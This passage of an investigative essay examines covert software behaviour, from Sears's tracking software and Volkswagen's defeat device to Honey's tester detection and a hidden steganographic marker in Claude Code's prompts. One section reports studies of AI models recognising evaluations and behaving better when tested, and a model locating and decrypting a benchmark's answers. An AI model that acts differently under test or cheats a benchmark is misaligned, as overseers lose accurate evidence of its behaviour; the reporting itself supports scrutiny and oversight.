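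The software, made by the research company comScore, tracked people nearly everywhere online. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), it sent back the text of secure pages, including bank statements, drug prescription records and library borrowing histories. It also sent details of web-based email that could show the sender, recipient and subject. But Sears said it tried to filter out passwords and account numbers.

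All this was in the licence, which the sign-up page displayed in a box that showed ten lines at a time. The description of the software began at about the 75th line. In *The Sears "Community" Installation of ComScore*, Edelman counted 54 boxfuls of text, with the main admission in the tenth. The installation screens never used comScore's name. The email called the software "VoiceFive" and the final prompt named a company called TMRG, so a cautious customer would not have known to search for comScore.

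Benjamin Googins, a researcher at the software company Computer Associates, published the first criticism in December 2007, and Edelman followed days later. Rob Harles, a Sears vice-president, replied to Googins that Sears "goes to great lengths to describe the tracking aspect" and that users could stop the installation from its progress bar. Edelman's video of the installation showed no progress bar and no way to stop. By the end of February, according to StopBadware's *My SHC Community*, Sears and comScore had changed the software and the pages leading up to it.

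The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sears agrees to settle spyware charges* (2009) puts enrolment at under 5,000 and quotes an FTC lawyer as saying that nobody alleged misuse of the data. The case matters because the FTC accepted that the software worked "substantially as described" in the licence but still treated the programme as deceptive. Its reason was that people would see only a short description, which gave a much narrower impression of the software than the licence did. A company that relies on its terms of service to disclose telemetry has the same problem.

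### Carrier IQ and an alarm that went too far

Carrier IQ, a California company, made diagnostic software that mobile networks used to find out, for example, where calls were dropping. Critics of the software got part of the story wrong in 2011, but MIT Technology Review's *Everything You Need to Know about CarrierIQ* (2011) reported that more than 141 million phones carried it, and that most owners neither knew about it nor could turn it off.

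That November, Trevor Eckhart, a 25-year-old system administrator, published an analysis arguing that the software logged in extensive detail what people did on their phones. He also posted copies of Carrier IQ's training materials, which he had found on its website. The company publicly replied that it was "counting and summarizing performance, not recording keystrokes", as PhoneArena's *Security researcher receives a cease-and-desist for exposing tracking software in Android devices* reports. It also threatened to sue him. According to the EFF, which took Eckhart's side, the company demanded that he hand over the contact details of everyone he had given the files to and issue a retraction it had already written. On 23 November Carrier IQ (2011) withdrew the threat, called it "misguided" and apologised.

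Eckhart then released a video in which his key presses and text messages appeared on a screen as the phone processed them. Many people concluded that Carrier IQ was sending everything they typed to the phone companies. CBS News cites an article alleging that Carrier IQ had probably broken wiretap laws "in millions of cases".

Dan Rosenberg, a security consultant, reverse-engineered the software on one Samsung phone to see what it could collect. *Dan Rosenberg Gives The Real Story On CarrierIQ* explains that the handset maker wrote the code that passed information to Carrier IQ's program. At the network's request, Carrier IQ wrote a profile that determined which of that information the program kept and uploaded. On Rosenberg's phone, the available information included location, app names, web page addresses, and the phone number and length of each text message. It did not include the text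 of messages, and it included key presses only when the owner was dialling a number.

Eckhart's video was nonetheless genuine. Soltani, who worked with Eckhart, explains in *Analysis of Carrier IQ Software* (2011) that on certain HTC phones sold by Sprint, the software wrote the contents of text messages, web addresses and dialled digits to the phone's system log. This was a breach of privacy because other parties could access the log. But the video showed only the log, not the data being sent over a network.

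Carrier IQ's denials were also partly wrong. In December it reported a bug that could capture text messages in some cases, such as when one arrived during a call. According to Research Live (2011), the company said that these messages were not in readable form and that it had fixed the bug. InformationWeek's *Carrier IQ* adds that the messages became part of the diagnostic data. Rosenberg had written that the software "cannot" collect message text, and had meant the word literally, but he had examined one phone and left out the information that came from its radio hardware.

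The early alarm about keystrokes was mostly wrong, but people were right to complain that they had no say in the collection. Rosenberg thought the data's purpose was benign, but he didn't think that was enough to justify collecting it. He put most of the responsibility on the handset makers and networks, which had the contracts with customers. Someone examining a coding agent could easily repeat Eckhart's mistake, because finding private material in a log on the user's machine does not show that the client sent it anywhere.

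### Televisions and an antivirus program

The Carrier IQ data at least related to running a phone network, but Vizio, an American television maker, collected data that its televisions did not need to work. From 2014 its internet-connected sets sampled the pixels on the screen and sent them to be matched against a database of programmes and films. This identified what people were watching second by second, even on a DVD player or cable box. The FTC and New Jersey later counted 11 million televisions and alleged that Vizio had added the function remotely to sets people already owned.

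The function was on by default under the name "Smart Interactivity", and the menu said it enabled "program offers and suggestions", so someone looking for a tracking setting would probably have missed it. Vizio was more open with investors, advertising its detailed viewing data as an asset when it planned to sell shares in 2015. ProPublica journalist Julia Angwin brought the practice to wide attention that November. Vizio replied that the data it shared did not personally identify anyone, but it shared IP addresses, which data companies could use to add a household's age, income and education to its viewing history.

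Researchers at Avast, a Czech antivirus company, examined a Vizio television the same month and found that it sent viewing data whether or not the owner had accepted the privacy policy. Avast was by then selling its own users' browsing histories through a subsidiary called Jumpshot.

Avast advertised its products partly as protection against online tracking. Its browser extension warned people about dangerous websites. In October 2019 Wladimir Palant, a software developer, recorded the extension's traffic and found that it sent Avast the full address of every page, the page's title and how the user had got there, along with a persistent identifier. Avast responded that the extension needed the addresses to do its job and that it did not store users' identities. The first claim was weak, because other services check for dangerous sites without receiving a person's whole browsing history. Claude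 Code's check, for example, sends only the site's name.

Palant's recording could show what data left the computer, but not what Avast did with it. In January 2020, journalists at PCMag and Motherboard published documents they had obtained, which showed that Jumpshot was selling records of individual clicks, each with a precise time and a device identifier. Avast had removed names and email addresses, but a shop that bought the data could match the time of a purchase to its own sales records, find out who the customer was, and then follow the same identifier across other websites. Avast shut Jumpshot down within days of the reports.

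Avast had described Jumpshot's business in a 2015 blog post, and in 2019 it started asking new users of its antivirus program for consent. But customers who had installed the product to avoid tracking had no reason to look for old blog posts. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a company acting contrary to what it has said.

### Meta, Yandex and the phone's local ports

Vizio and Avast sent their data over ordinary internet connections, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Russian company Yandex used a route within the phone. Researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, Radboud University and KU Leuven disclosed the Meta and Yandex method in June 2025 under the name "Local Mess".

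Android apps can listen on local ports, which other programs on the same phone can contact. Browsers allowed websites to contact these ports too. Millions of websites contain Meta's Pixel, code that measures advertising. When someone who had logged in to the Facebook or Instagram app visited one of these websites in a browser on the same phone, the Pixel passed the app a cookie containing a browser identifier through a local port. The app sent that identifier to Meta along with the user's account identity. Meta could then link the visit to a named person, even if that person had never logged in to Facebook in the browser.

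This got around several protections. A browser normally keeps one website's cookies from others, and Android normally keeps apps apart. Clearing cookies helped only until the next visit to a site with the Pixel, which made the link again. Private browsing did not reliably prevent the link.

Yandex had used a similar method through its own measurement code since 2017, while the researchers dated Meta's use to September 2024. The method therefore went undetected for about eight years at Yandex and nine months at Meta. Yandex may have escaped notice for longer because some of its apps waited up to about three days after installation before they started listening. The researchers suspected that this delay was meant to evade investigation, and an afternoon's test would have missed the listening.

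Neither company had told users about the link, and the websites' owners seem not to have known either. Some web developers had noticed the Pixel contacting local ports in 2024 and asked about it on Meta's developer forum, but got no explanation. Meta stopped the practice on the day of the disclosure. It said it had paused the feature while it discussed "a potential miscommunication" with Google about how Google's policies applied. Yandex said its feature collected no sensitive information and only improved personalisation in its apps. Google, which makes Android, said the behaviour violated its security and privacy principles.

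Meta treats the matter as a disagreement over rules, but the method is hard to explain as an accident. Somebody had to write code for the websites and matching code for the apps, and Meta changed its technique several times during those nine months. On the scale, this looks like disguise as well as non-disclosure, because part of the traffic used a protocol intended for video calls, with the cookie placed in a field meant for something else.

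### Windows 10, the documented version

Windows 10 also sent Microsoft a great deal of telemetry. At its release in July 2015, the default setting reported crashes, the computer's hardware and software, how people used apps and, in some cases, parts of a document that was open when a program failed. Users of the Home and Pro editions could reduce the reporting to a level called "Basic" but could not turn it off. Only the business and education editions allowed a lower level.

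Microsoft disclosed from the start that this telemetry existed, in its privacy statement and in the settings. Critics objected that the descriptions were vague and that there was no way to turn it off. In August 2015, reporters at Ars Technica recorded the traffic and found that Windows contacted Microsoft's servers even with the relevant features turned off. Microsoft said that some of these connections delivered updates to the search function and carried no search data. In September, Terry Myerson, the head of its Windows division, published a general defence, saying that the company collected the data to make Windows reliable and did not scan people's emails or files to target adverts.

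That did not satisfy the critics, and European data-protection regulators began to press the company too. In April 2017 Microsoft published an event-by-event list of the data Windows sent at the Basic level, and said it had cut the amount by about half. A year later it added a viewer that let owners inspect the diagnostic data their computers were sending. Users still couldn't switch the telemetry off, but a researcher could now compare the published list with what a computer sent and report any difference. Lenovo's customers had no such list for VisualDiscovery, nor did people whose phones carried Carrier IQ.

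## How does software recognise a test, and have AI products done the same?

Comparing Microsoft's published list with a computer's traffic works only if the software behaves the same way while someone is checking. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. From 2009 to 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 cars in the United States with a defeat device, a design that recognises a test and makes the product behave better during it than in ordinary use. In the laboratory, these cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

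### How the engine software recognised a test

Regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published profile that sets the car's speed for each second. The American city test lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Because the profile is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

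The most detailed account of the mechanism is *How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the engine control unit's software. They also used technical documents from Bosch, which made the unit. Some of the documents came from car-tuning websites, so the researchers could not be certain they were genuine, but the key parts matched the code. The documents refer to test mode as the "acoustic condition". The name probably comes from an Audi function that altered fuel injection, which affects how noisy a diesel engine is.

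In the versions they describe in most detail, the engine started in test mode and left it only when something ruled out a test:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C, for example) that nearly every start passed. The minimum pressure, 795 hectopascals, would exclude a start high in the mountains.
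2. As the car moved, the software tracked the time and the distance covered. It compared these with stored pairs of curves. Each pair marked the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by each moment of a particular test.
3. If the car left the band between two curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
4. Once the car had left every band, the engine switched to road mode. Enough engine revolutions, or enough time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point, could also trigger the switch.

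A driver who joins a motorway straight away and drives at 110 km/h covers the distance of the city test in about ten minutes instead of 31. The car soon falls outside all the bands, and from then on the software no longer limits the engine's emissions.

The software didn't have to recognise ordinary driving reliably. A car that stayed in test mode on the road only ran clean for longer, but one that left test mode on the rollers could have failed the emissions test. Running clean strained the exhaust system, though, and in 2012 parts began to fail on customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a steering check, because nobody turns the steering wheel during a test on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than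 20 degrees from straight for over a second helped to rule out a test.

In test mode, the engine could feed more of its exhaust back into its air intake, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. The soot wears out a filter that American rules required to last 120,000 miles. According to New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's would have lasted only 50,000 under normal load. Recirculating less exhaust on the road protected the filter but released more nitrogen oxides. The larger 3-litre engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution and used less of it on the road, so Volkswagen could fit a smaller tank, leaving more boot space, and drivers could go longer between services.

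Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for these curves automatically. Of the 924 versions of Volkswagen engine software it analysed, 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. They confirmed that the device changed exhaust recirculation in at least 247. The code seems to have come from Bosch, while the carmaker chose the settings that made it work. They also found a simpler device in a Fiat, which used a timer to reduce exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about when a standard test ends.

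### Three cars on five routes

The people who exposed Volkswagen knew none of this and weren't looking for a cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to slides from West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). America had stricter limits, so the ICCT paid the university about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) to test diesel cars sold there.

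*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of tests on three cars, two rented and one from a private owner. Each carried more than 300 kilograms of people and portable measuring equipment. The report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

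| Car | Exhaust treatment | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores nitrogen oxides | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another maker) | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

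The five routes covered a motorway near Los Angeles, a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit even on the downtown Los Angeles route, which was nearly the same as the route used to design the original American city test. The engines were also already warm, so they should have run cleaner than in the laboratory test, which includes a cold start.

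On an extra trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, Vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches, with cruise control set to 120 km/h, they stayed below it. The car's equipment could therefore meet the limit on a real road, at least under easy conditions.

None of this proved that Volkswagen was cheating. European researchers had already measured diesel cars emitting four to seven times the limit on the road, and high emissions could have innocent causes, such as urea injection working poorly when slow traffic keeps the exhaust cool. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) combined the American results with road data on European cars and found that the 15 cars, over 97 trips, emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. But Vehicle C's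 results made it harder to argue that no diesel could meet the American limit on the road.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the statement of facts it agreed with the US Department of Justice shows what its staff knew. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and could "absolutely not be used" in the American cars. That November, other engineers took their objections to a senior supervisor, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, when engineers explained why exhaust parts were failing, two supervisors told them to destroy the document that showed how the software worked. This is much stronger evidence of intent than anyone has found about Sony BMG.

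Volkswagen employees learned of the road tests in about March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators. Supervisors decided to hide the defeat device "while appearing to cooperate". In April the task force presented an estimate of the fines the company could face if regulators found out. In October Volkswagen representatives told the California Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference between the road and laboratory results.

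Around 2014 the company updated the software in customers' cars during maintenance and told them the update was an improvement. The update also added the steering check, which made the defeat device better at recognising a test.

The excuses lasted because each was plausible. Diesel cars often did pollute more on the road than in tests, and measuring the exhaust could show how much a car emitted but not why. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests. They made more progress by threatening to withhold the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that would keep the secret at the next day's meeting. An employee ignored the script there and said that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer.

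Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device to regulators on 3 September, and the EPA made it public on 18 September. The device had gone undetected for more than six years. Meanwhile, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. On 2 November the company denied that its 3-litre engines had forbidden software. Seventeen days later, Audi's representatives conceded that those engines contained a defeat device too.

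### Honey and the professional testers

A browser extension can recognise its testers more directly than engine software can, because it has access to information about its users. Honey, a PayPal browser extension, looks for discount codes while people shop online. In December 2025 Ben Edelman, who had earlier exposed how Sears obscured its tracking, published evidence that Honey was recognising its testers in this way.

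The browser extension Honey earns money from commissions. When a reader follows a website's link to a product and buys it, the shop usually pays a commission to the owner of the link the buyer clicked last. An extension is present at the checkout, so it could take nearly every commission by offering its own link at the last moment. The networks that handle these payments therefore require extensions to "stand down", or show no link, when another website has already referred the buyer. Edelman (2026) writes in *Honey Hiding from Testers* that most such extensions have been caught breaking this rule at some time. Honey's conduct was worse because it obeyed the rule for people who looked like testers and broke it for others.

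Edelman (2025), in *Honey’s Dieselgate*, describes four signs of a possible tester:

- The account was less than 30 days old.
- The user had earned few reward points.
- The user was on a blacklist kept on Honey's servers.
- The browser held cookies showing that the user had logged in to a site for affiliate-marketing professionals.

Any one of these was enough to make Honey stand down. The code also looked for the word "test" in the user's email address. With the blacklist, Honey could use its server to make the extension behave properly for someone who complained, without changing how it behaved for everyone else.

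A YouTuber known as MegaLag had worked out most of this and asked Edelman to check it. When Edelman's account had few points, Honey stood down. He then tricked the extension into treating him as someone with tens of thousands of points, and it showed its offer. When he logged in to a commission network's site and changed nothing else, it stood down again. Honey's telemetry also included the reason for each decision, in the same abbreviations as its settings file and source code, which is unusually good evidence to get from a recording of traffic.

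The most damaging part is the check for cookies that suggest a shopper works in affiliate marketing. It is hard to think of an honest reason for this check, whereas Honey might have had some commercial reason to treat new customers differently from old ones.

Some of Edelman's details are less certain. He gives Booking.com's threshold as 120,000 points, but the file he reproduces sets it at 1,001 and uses 120,000 for a different setting. That file, from October 2025, has no minimum account age, although a 2022 version had one for a single network. Edelman also has an interest in the subject, as chief scientist at a company that monitors affiliate marketing, but none of this affects the tests he recorded.

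Honey did not deny the behaviour in its reply, which *In Reply to Honey's Response* (Edelman, 2026) quotes from the trade publication Hello Partner. The company said that it had identified the code, which "no longer has an impact", that the code was older than PayPal's purchase of Honey, and that it seemed to affect less than 0.1% of traffic. PayPal completed the purchase in January 2020, and Edelman answers that somebody kept changing the settings while PayPal owned Honey. In June 2022 most shops had no minimum number of points, but by October 2025 the usual minimum was 65,000, worth $650.

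The 0.1% is harder to interpret. Edelman takes it to mean the share of users with professional cookies, and says that hiding from testers is wrong however few they are. But few shoppers can have earned $650 in points, so it could also mean the share of traffic on which Honey broke the rule. If so, the practice had become rare by 2025, though the figure is little evidence about earlier years, when the thresholds were much lower. Ryan Hudson, a co-founder who left in early 2022, also defended the extension, but said he had "no current knowledge of the business", according to PPC Land's *Honey co-founder Ryan Hudson defends extension amid fraud detection allegations*.

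### A special model for the leaderboard

AI developers have a strong reason to do well on tests, because customers and journalists use the scores to compare models. One influential ranking in 2025 came from LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to score each model.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from a different version, which Meta described in its announcement as an "experimental chat version" and, in a note under one of the charts, as optimised for conversation. The downloadable model was plainer. Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version gave long, chatty answers full of emoji.

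LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It also added the version Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd.

A Meta spokeswoman replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

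Meta tuned one version of Llama 4 for LMArena and released another. Staff chose which model to submit, and nothing in Llama 4 recognised the test, so Meta did not build a defeat device. A carmaker would be doing something similar if it prepared a special car for the laboratory and disclosed this in the brochure's small print. The degree of concealment was close to that in the Sears case, where the disclosure was accurate but easy to miss.

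*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, argues that the problem went beyond one model. They analysed about two million LMArena contests and found that a few large developers could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before Llama 4's release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but their argument does not depend on trusting them.

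If all 27 versions were equally good and their measured scores differed only by luck, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. To see how much luck matters in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 17 points apart. They also trained a model on data from LMArena, which roughly doubled its win rate on similar questions but did not improve its score on a general test of knowledge.

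LMArena replied that the paper contained errors, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. New votes after a model's release gradually correct for luck but not for tuning, since a model trained to please LMArena's voters will keep pleasing them. Meta's main answer was still the one it gave in April, that it tries out many versions.

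### Models that notice they are being tested

With Llama 4, people at Meta chose which model took the test. But a model may also recognise a test by itself. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The clues are often obvious. A scenario may involve a fictional company whose secret files have been left unprotected, or a question may be written like one in an exam.

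Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts, one that monitors whether a test is under way and one that changes the product's behaviour accordingly. Needham and colleagues show that AI models can detect when they are being tested, and developers have found some evidence that models behave differently as a result.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety test. One transcript includes the line "I think you're testing me". Anthropic then found and suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to suspecting a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased, so the model's good results were partly due to recognising the test. Even with those patterns suppressed, it generally did no worse than earlier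 Claude models.

OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research found something similar that month in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing a task badly on purpose. The rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited its written reasoning to say that it was in a test, and more when they removed such thoughts. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the researchers could not say how much.

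In both cases the models, like Volkswagen's cars, behaved better when they recognised a test. A model that recognises a test can also cheat on it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while using the web to answer hard research questions, had twice worked out that its question came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

### Who made the model do it?

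At Volkswagen, engineers wrote the curves into the software, objected to what they were doing, and were ordered to continue. Nobody has shown that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI told a model to behave better during tests, but a model can learn to do so without instructions. Developers often train models on artificial scenarios and reward them for behaving well. A model that learns to behave well everywhere will earn the reward, but so will one that learns to behave well only when a scenario looks artificial. The training rewards both equally unless it also includes situations that the model takes for real.

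A learned habit of this kind is not covert behaviour as defined at the start, because the company did not intend it. Anthropic and OpenAI also looked for differences between their models' behaviour in tests and in normal use, and published the evidence themselves. Volkswagen's employees spent eighteen months inventing explanations for a difference that outsiders had measured.

This defence is weaker if a company knows that its model behaves better when it recognises a test and advertises the test results without disclosing this. The omission is then deliberate, even though the company did not intend the model's behaviour. The incentive is also much like Volkswagen's, since better results help sell the product and checking how far they hold in ordinary use takes effort.

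A learned habit is also harder for outsiders to find. Contag and colleagues could search hundreds of engine programs for curves that matched official tests, and Edelman could read Honey's settings. A model has no such lines of code, only billions of numbers adjusted in training. Edelman's other method works better here, because an outsider can give a model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and compare what it does. The second version is hard to make convincing, and a model that detects the test will behave well both times.

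Most of a coding agent's client, by contrast, is ordinary code. A company could add code to it that checks for a researcher's account or network, much as Honey did, and people would be as responsible for that as they were at Volkswagen.

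## What did Anthropic's Claude Code hide in its prompts?

In June 2026, developers found a check of this sort in Claude Code, though it looked for Chinese companies and unauthorised resellers, not researchers. The client recorded the results by changing the punctuation in the sentence that gives the model today's date. Anthropic had not told users about this, but one of its engineers confirmed it within about a day.

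A web developer known as Thereallo published the relevant code on 30 June in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Thereallo had examined a copy of version 2.1.196 that carried Anthropic's digital signature, so nobody else had tampered with it.

### Three questions and an apostrophe

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's address, but users can change this with a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. Companies often use it to send requests through a gateway, a server that passes them on and lets the company control spending or keep records. Anthropic recommends the setting for that purpose, as the security vendor Penligent notes in *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*. If the setting was empty or held Anthropic's address, as it did for most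 users, the marker code exited without changing the date.

With any other address, the client checked three things:

1. Was the computer's time zone set to Shanghai or Urumqi?
2. Did the gateway's address match a built-in list of domains?
3. Did the address contain one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu", associated with Chinese AI developers?

The domain list had 147 entries, according to *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Some belonged to resellers, with names like claude-opus.top. Others belonged to large Chinese companies such as Baidu and ByteDance, perhaps because their staff reach Claude through a gateway on the company network, as one Hacker News commenter suggested. The entry "cn" matched every address under China's national domain.

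The time zone determined how the client wrote the date. If it was Shanghai or Urumqi, slashes replaced the hyphens. The other two answers determined the apostrophe in "Today's". Computers store each character as a number, and several characters with different numbers look like an apostrophe:

| Gateway's address | Character in "Today's" | Its number in Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe | U+0027 |
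| On the domain list | Right single quotation mark | U+2019 |
| Contains a keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe | U+02BC |
| Both | Modifier letter prime | U+02B9 |

Two separators and four apostrophes make 2 × 4 = 8 possible sentences, which is three bits of information, one for each yes-or-no question. Suppose a developer in London uses an employer's gateway that matches nothing. The client sends the ordinary sentence:

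`Today's date is 2026-06-30.`

A developer in Shanghai uses a gateway whose address ends in moonshot.ai, which is on the domain list and also contains a keyword. That client sends:

`Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.`

Anyone who looks can see the slashes, but plenty of people write dates that way. The apostrophes are almost impossible to tell apart in many fonts. Word processors insert the second one automatically, so even someone who noticed it probably wouldn't find it suspicious.

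Anthropic had also scrambled the two lists. It combined each character's numeric code with 91 using XOR, an operation that anyone can undo by repeating it, so "cn" became "85". It then used a standard encoding to turn the result into letters and digits. A search of the program for "baidu" or "deepseek" would not have found the lists, but this wasn't encryption, since the key was in the program.

### What reached Anthropic

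The marker carried only the three answers, not the gateway's address, any files or passwords, or an identifier for the computer. Penligent also found no evidence that it gave anyone remote access, so "backdoor", a popular name for it at the time, was wrong. But the answers were not necessarily anonymous, because in the code Thereallo published, the client puts the date in the same block of text as the user's email address, if the client has it.

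Claude Code marked only the requests that went to somebody else's server. This puzzled several people on Hacker News, and others there worked out the likely reason. A reseller opens accounts with Anthropic, gives its customers a gateway address, and forwards their requests to Claude. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and server, which may be nowhere near China. The marker was part of the prompt, so it was forwarded too. An AI developer could run the same kind of gateway and save the questions and answers as training data. If the gateway instead passed a request to another company's model, the marker never reached Anthropic.

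Outsiders can read the client's code but not the server's, so they don't know what Anthropic did with the markers. Many users in China lost their accounts that same week, according to *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). No public evidence links those bans to the markers, and Anthropic had other ways to identify accounts.

Turning off telemetry would probably not have disabled the marker. The marker functions that Thereallo published do not check Claude Code's telemetry setting. Claude Code also sent their result inside the conversation with the model, which it has to send anyway.

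This was disguise on the scale of concealment. It resembles Meta's use of a video-call field to carry a cookie, although Meta's method collected far more data about far more people.

### From April to July

Reddit user LegitMichel777 posted the same discovery on 30 June and traced the code back to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits this user with exposing the code first and reports that that version's release notes did not mention it. The detection lag was 89 days, much shorter than Sony BMG's or Meta's. Security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the finding in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*.

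Anthropic's engineer said the experiment began in March, which doesn't quite fit a first release on 2 April. The company may have tested it internally first, or an earlier version may have contained it. People can check at least one earlier version, because Anthropic had just published its source code by mistake.

That leak came at the end of March, when Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the original source. One developer posted the reconstructed code, more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, on X. By the time Anthropic withdrew it, people had made over 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic blamed "human error" in packaging the release and said that no customer data was exposed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had leaked Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s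 Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code in the new leak that appeared to scan users' messages for signs of frustration. Other leaked code concealed the AI's part in the work it helped to produce. The leak itself was a repeated competence violation, as nobody has suggested that Anthropic meant to give its competitors the source code.

Reports disagree about when Anthropic removed the marker. Agentpedia gives version 2.1.197, in the early hours of 1 July, while IT Home gives 2 July. Version 2.1.198, on 1 July, fits the evidence best. The engineer, Thariq Shihipar, promised the removal in "tomorrow's release". The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) had reported this promise by 12:56 on 1 July, Beijing time, in *中国用户被针对！Anthropic承认私藏“木马”Claude信任崩塌，网友直呼太可怕* (2026). It was still the evening of 30 June in California, so "tomorrow" meant 1 July. IT Home seems to have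 counted from the date in Beijing.

Version 2.1.197 is too early to be the release that removed the marker. Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks software releases, dates that version's package to 29 June, before the marker became public (*Claude Code 2.1.197*, 2026). It dates the next version to 1 July at 06:17 UTC (*Claude Code 2.1.198*, 2026). Neither version's release notes from Anthropic mention the removal, so only a comparison of the code could confirm its date.

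The notes for 29 June do disclose a different rule with the same trigger: starting that day, Claude Code disabled its Remote Control feature when the user pointed it at a non-Anthropic address. Unlike an apostrophe, which users were unlikely to notice, they would have noticed this change without the notes.

### What Anthropic said about it

Shihipar, who works on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. He added that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while".

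This was a better first response than Sony BMG's or Lenovo's. Shihipar did not deny the behaviour or call it a bug, which leaves little doubt that it was deliberate. The stated purpose also fits the code, since the lists contain resellers and AI developers. The marker shipped more than two months before the United States imposed export controls on 12 June, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that those controls may have prompted it.

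The claim that the marker was already due for removal is harder to assess. The marker was still in a version that Anthropic signed the day before the exposure, but temporary code often remains after it is no longer needed. A dated entry in Anthropic's internal records could show that someone had planned to delete it. The claim is convenient because it makes the marker sound unimportant, similar to how PayPal played down Honey's tester-detecting code.

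A week after the exposure, Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had published no detailed report. Belanger (2026) reported in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that the company had not replied to Ars Technica's questions either. A spokesperson gave the Washington Post a statement, but it was about the dangers of distillation by Chinese companies. Shihipar's explanation left out why the marker was hidden, how many requests carried it, what the servers did with it and how long Anthropic kept the results. Zhidongxi pointed out that the first of these was people's main complaint.

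### The dispute over distillation

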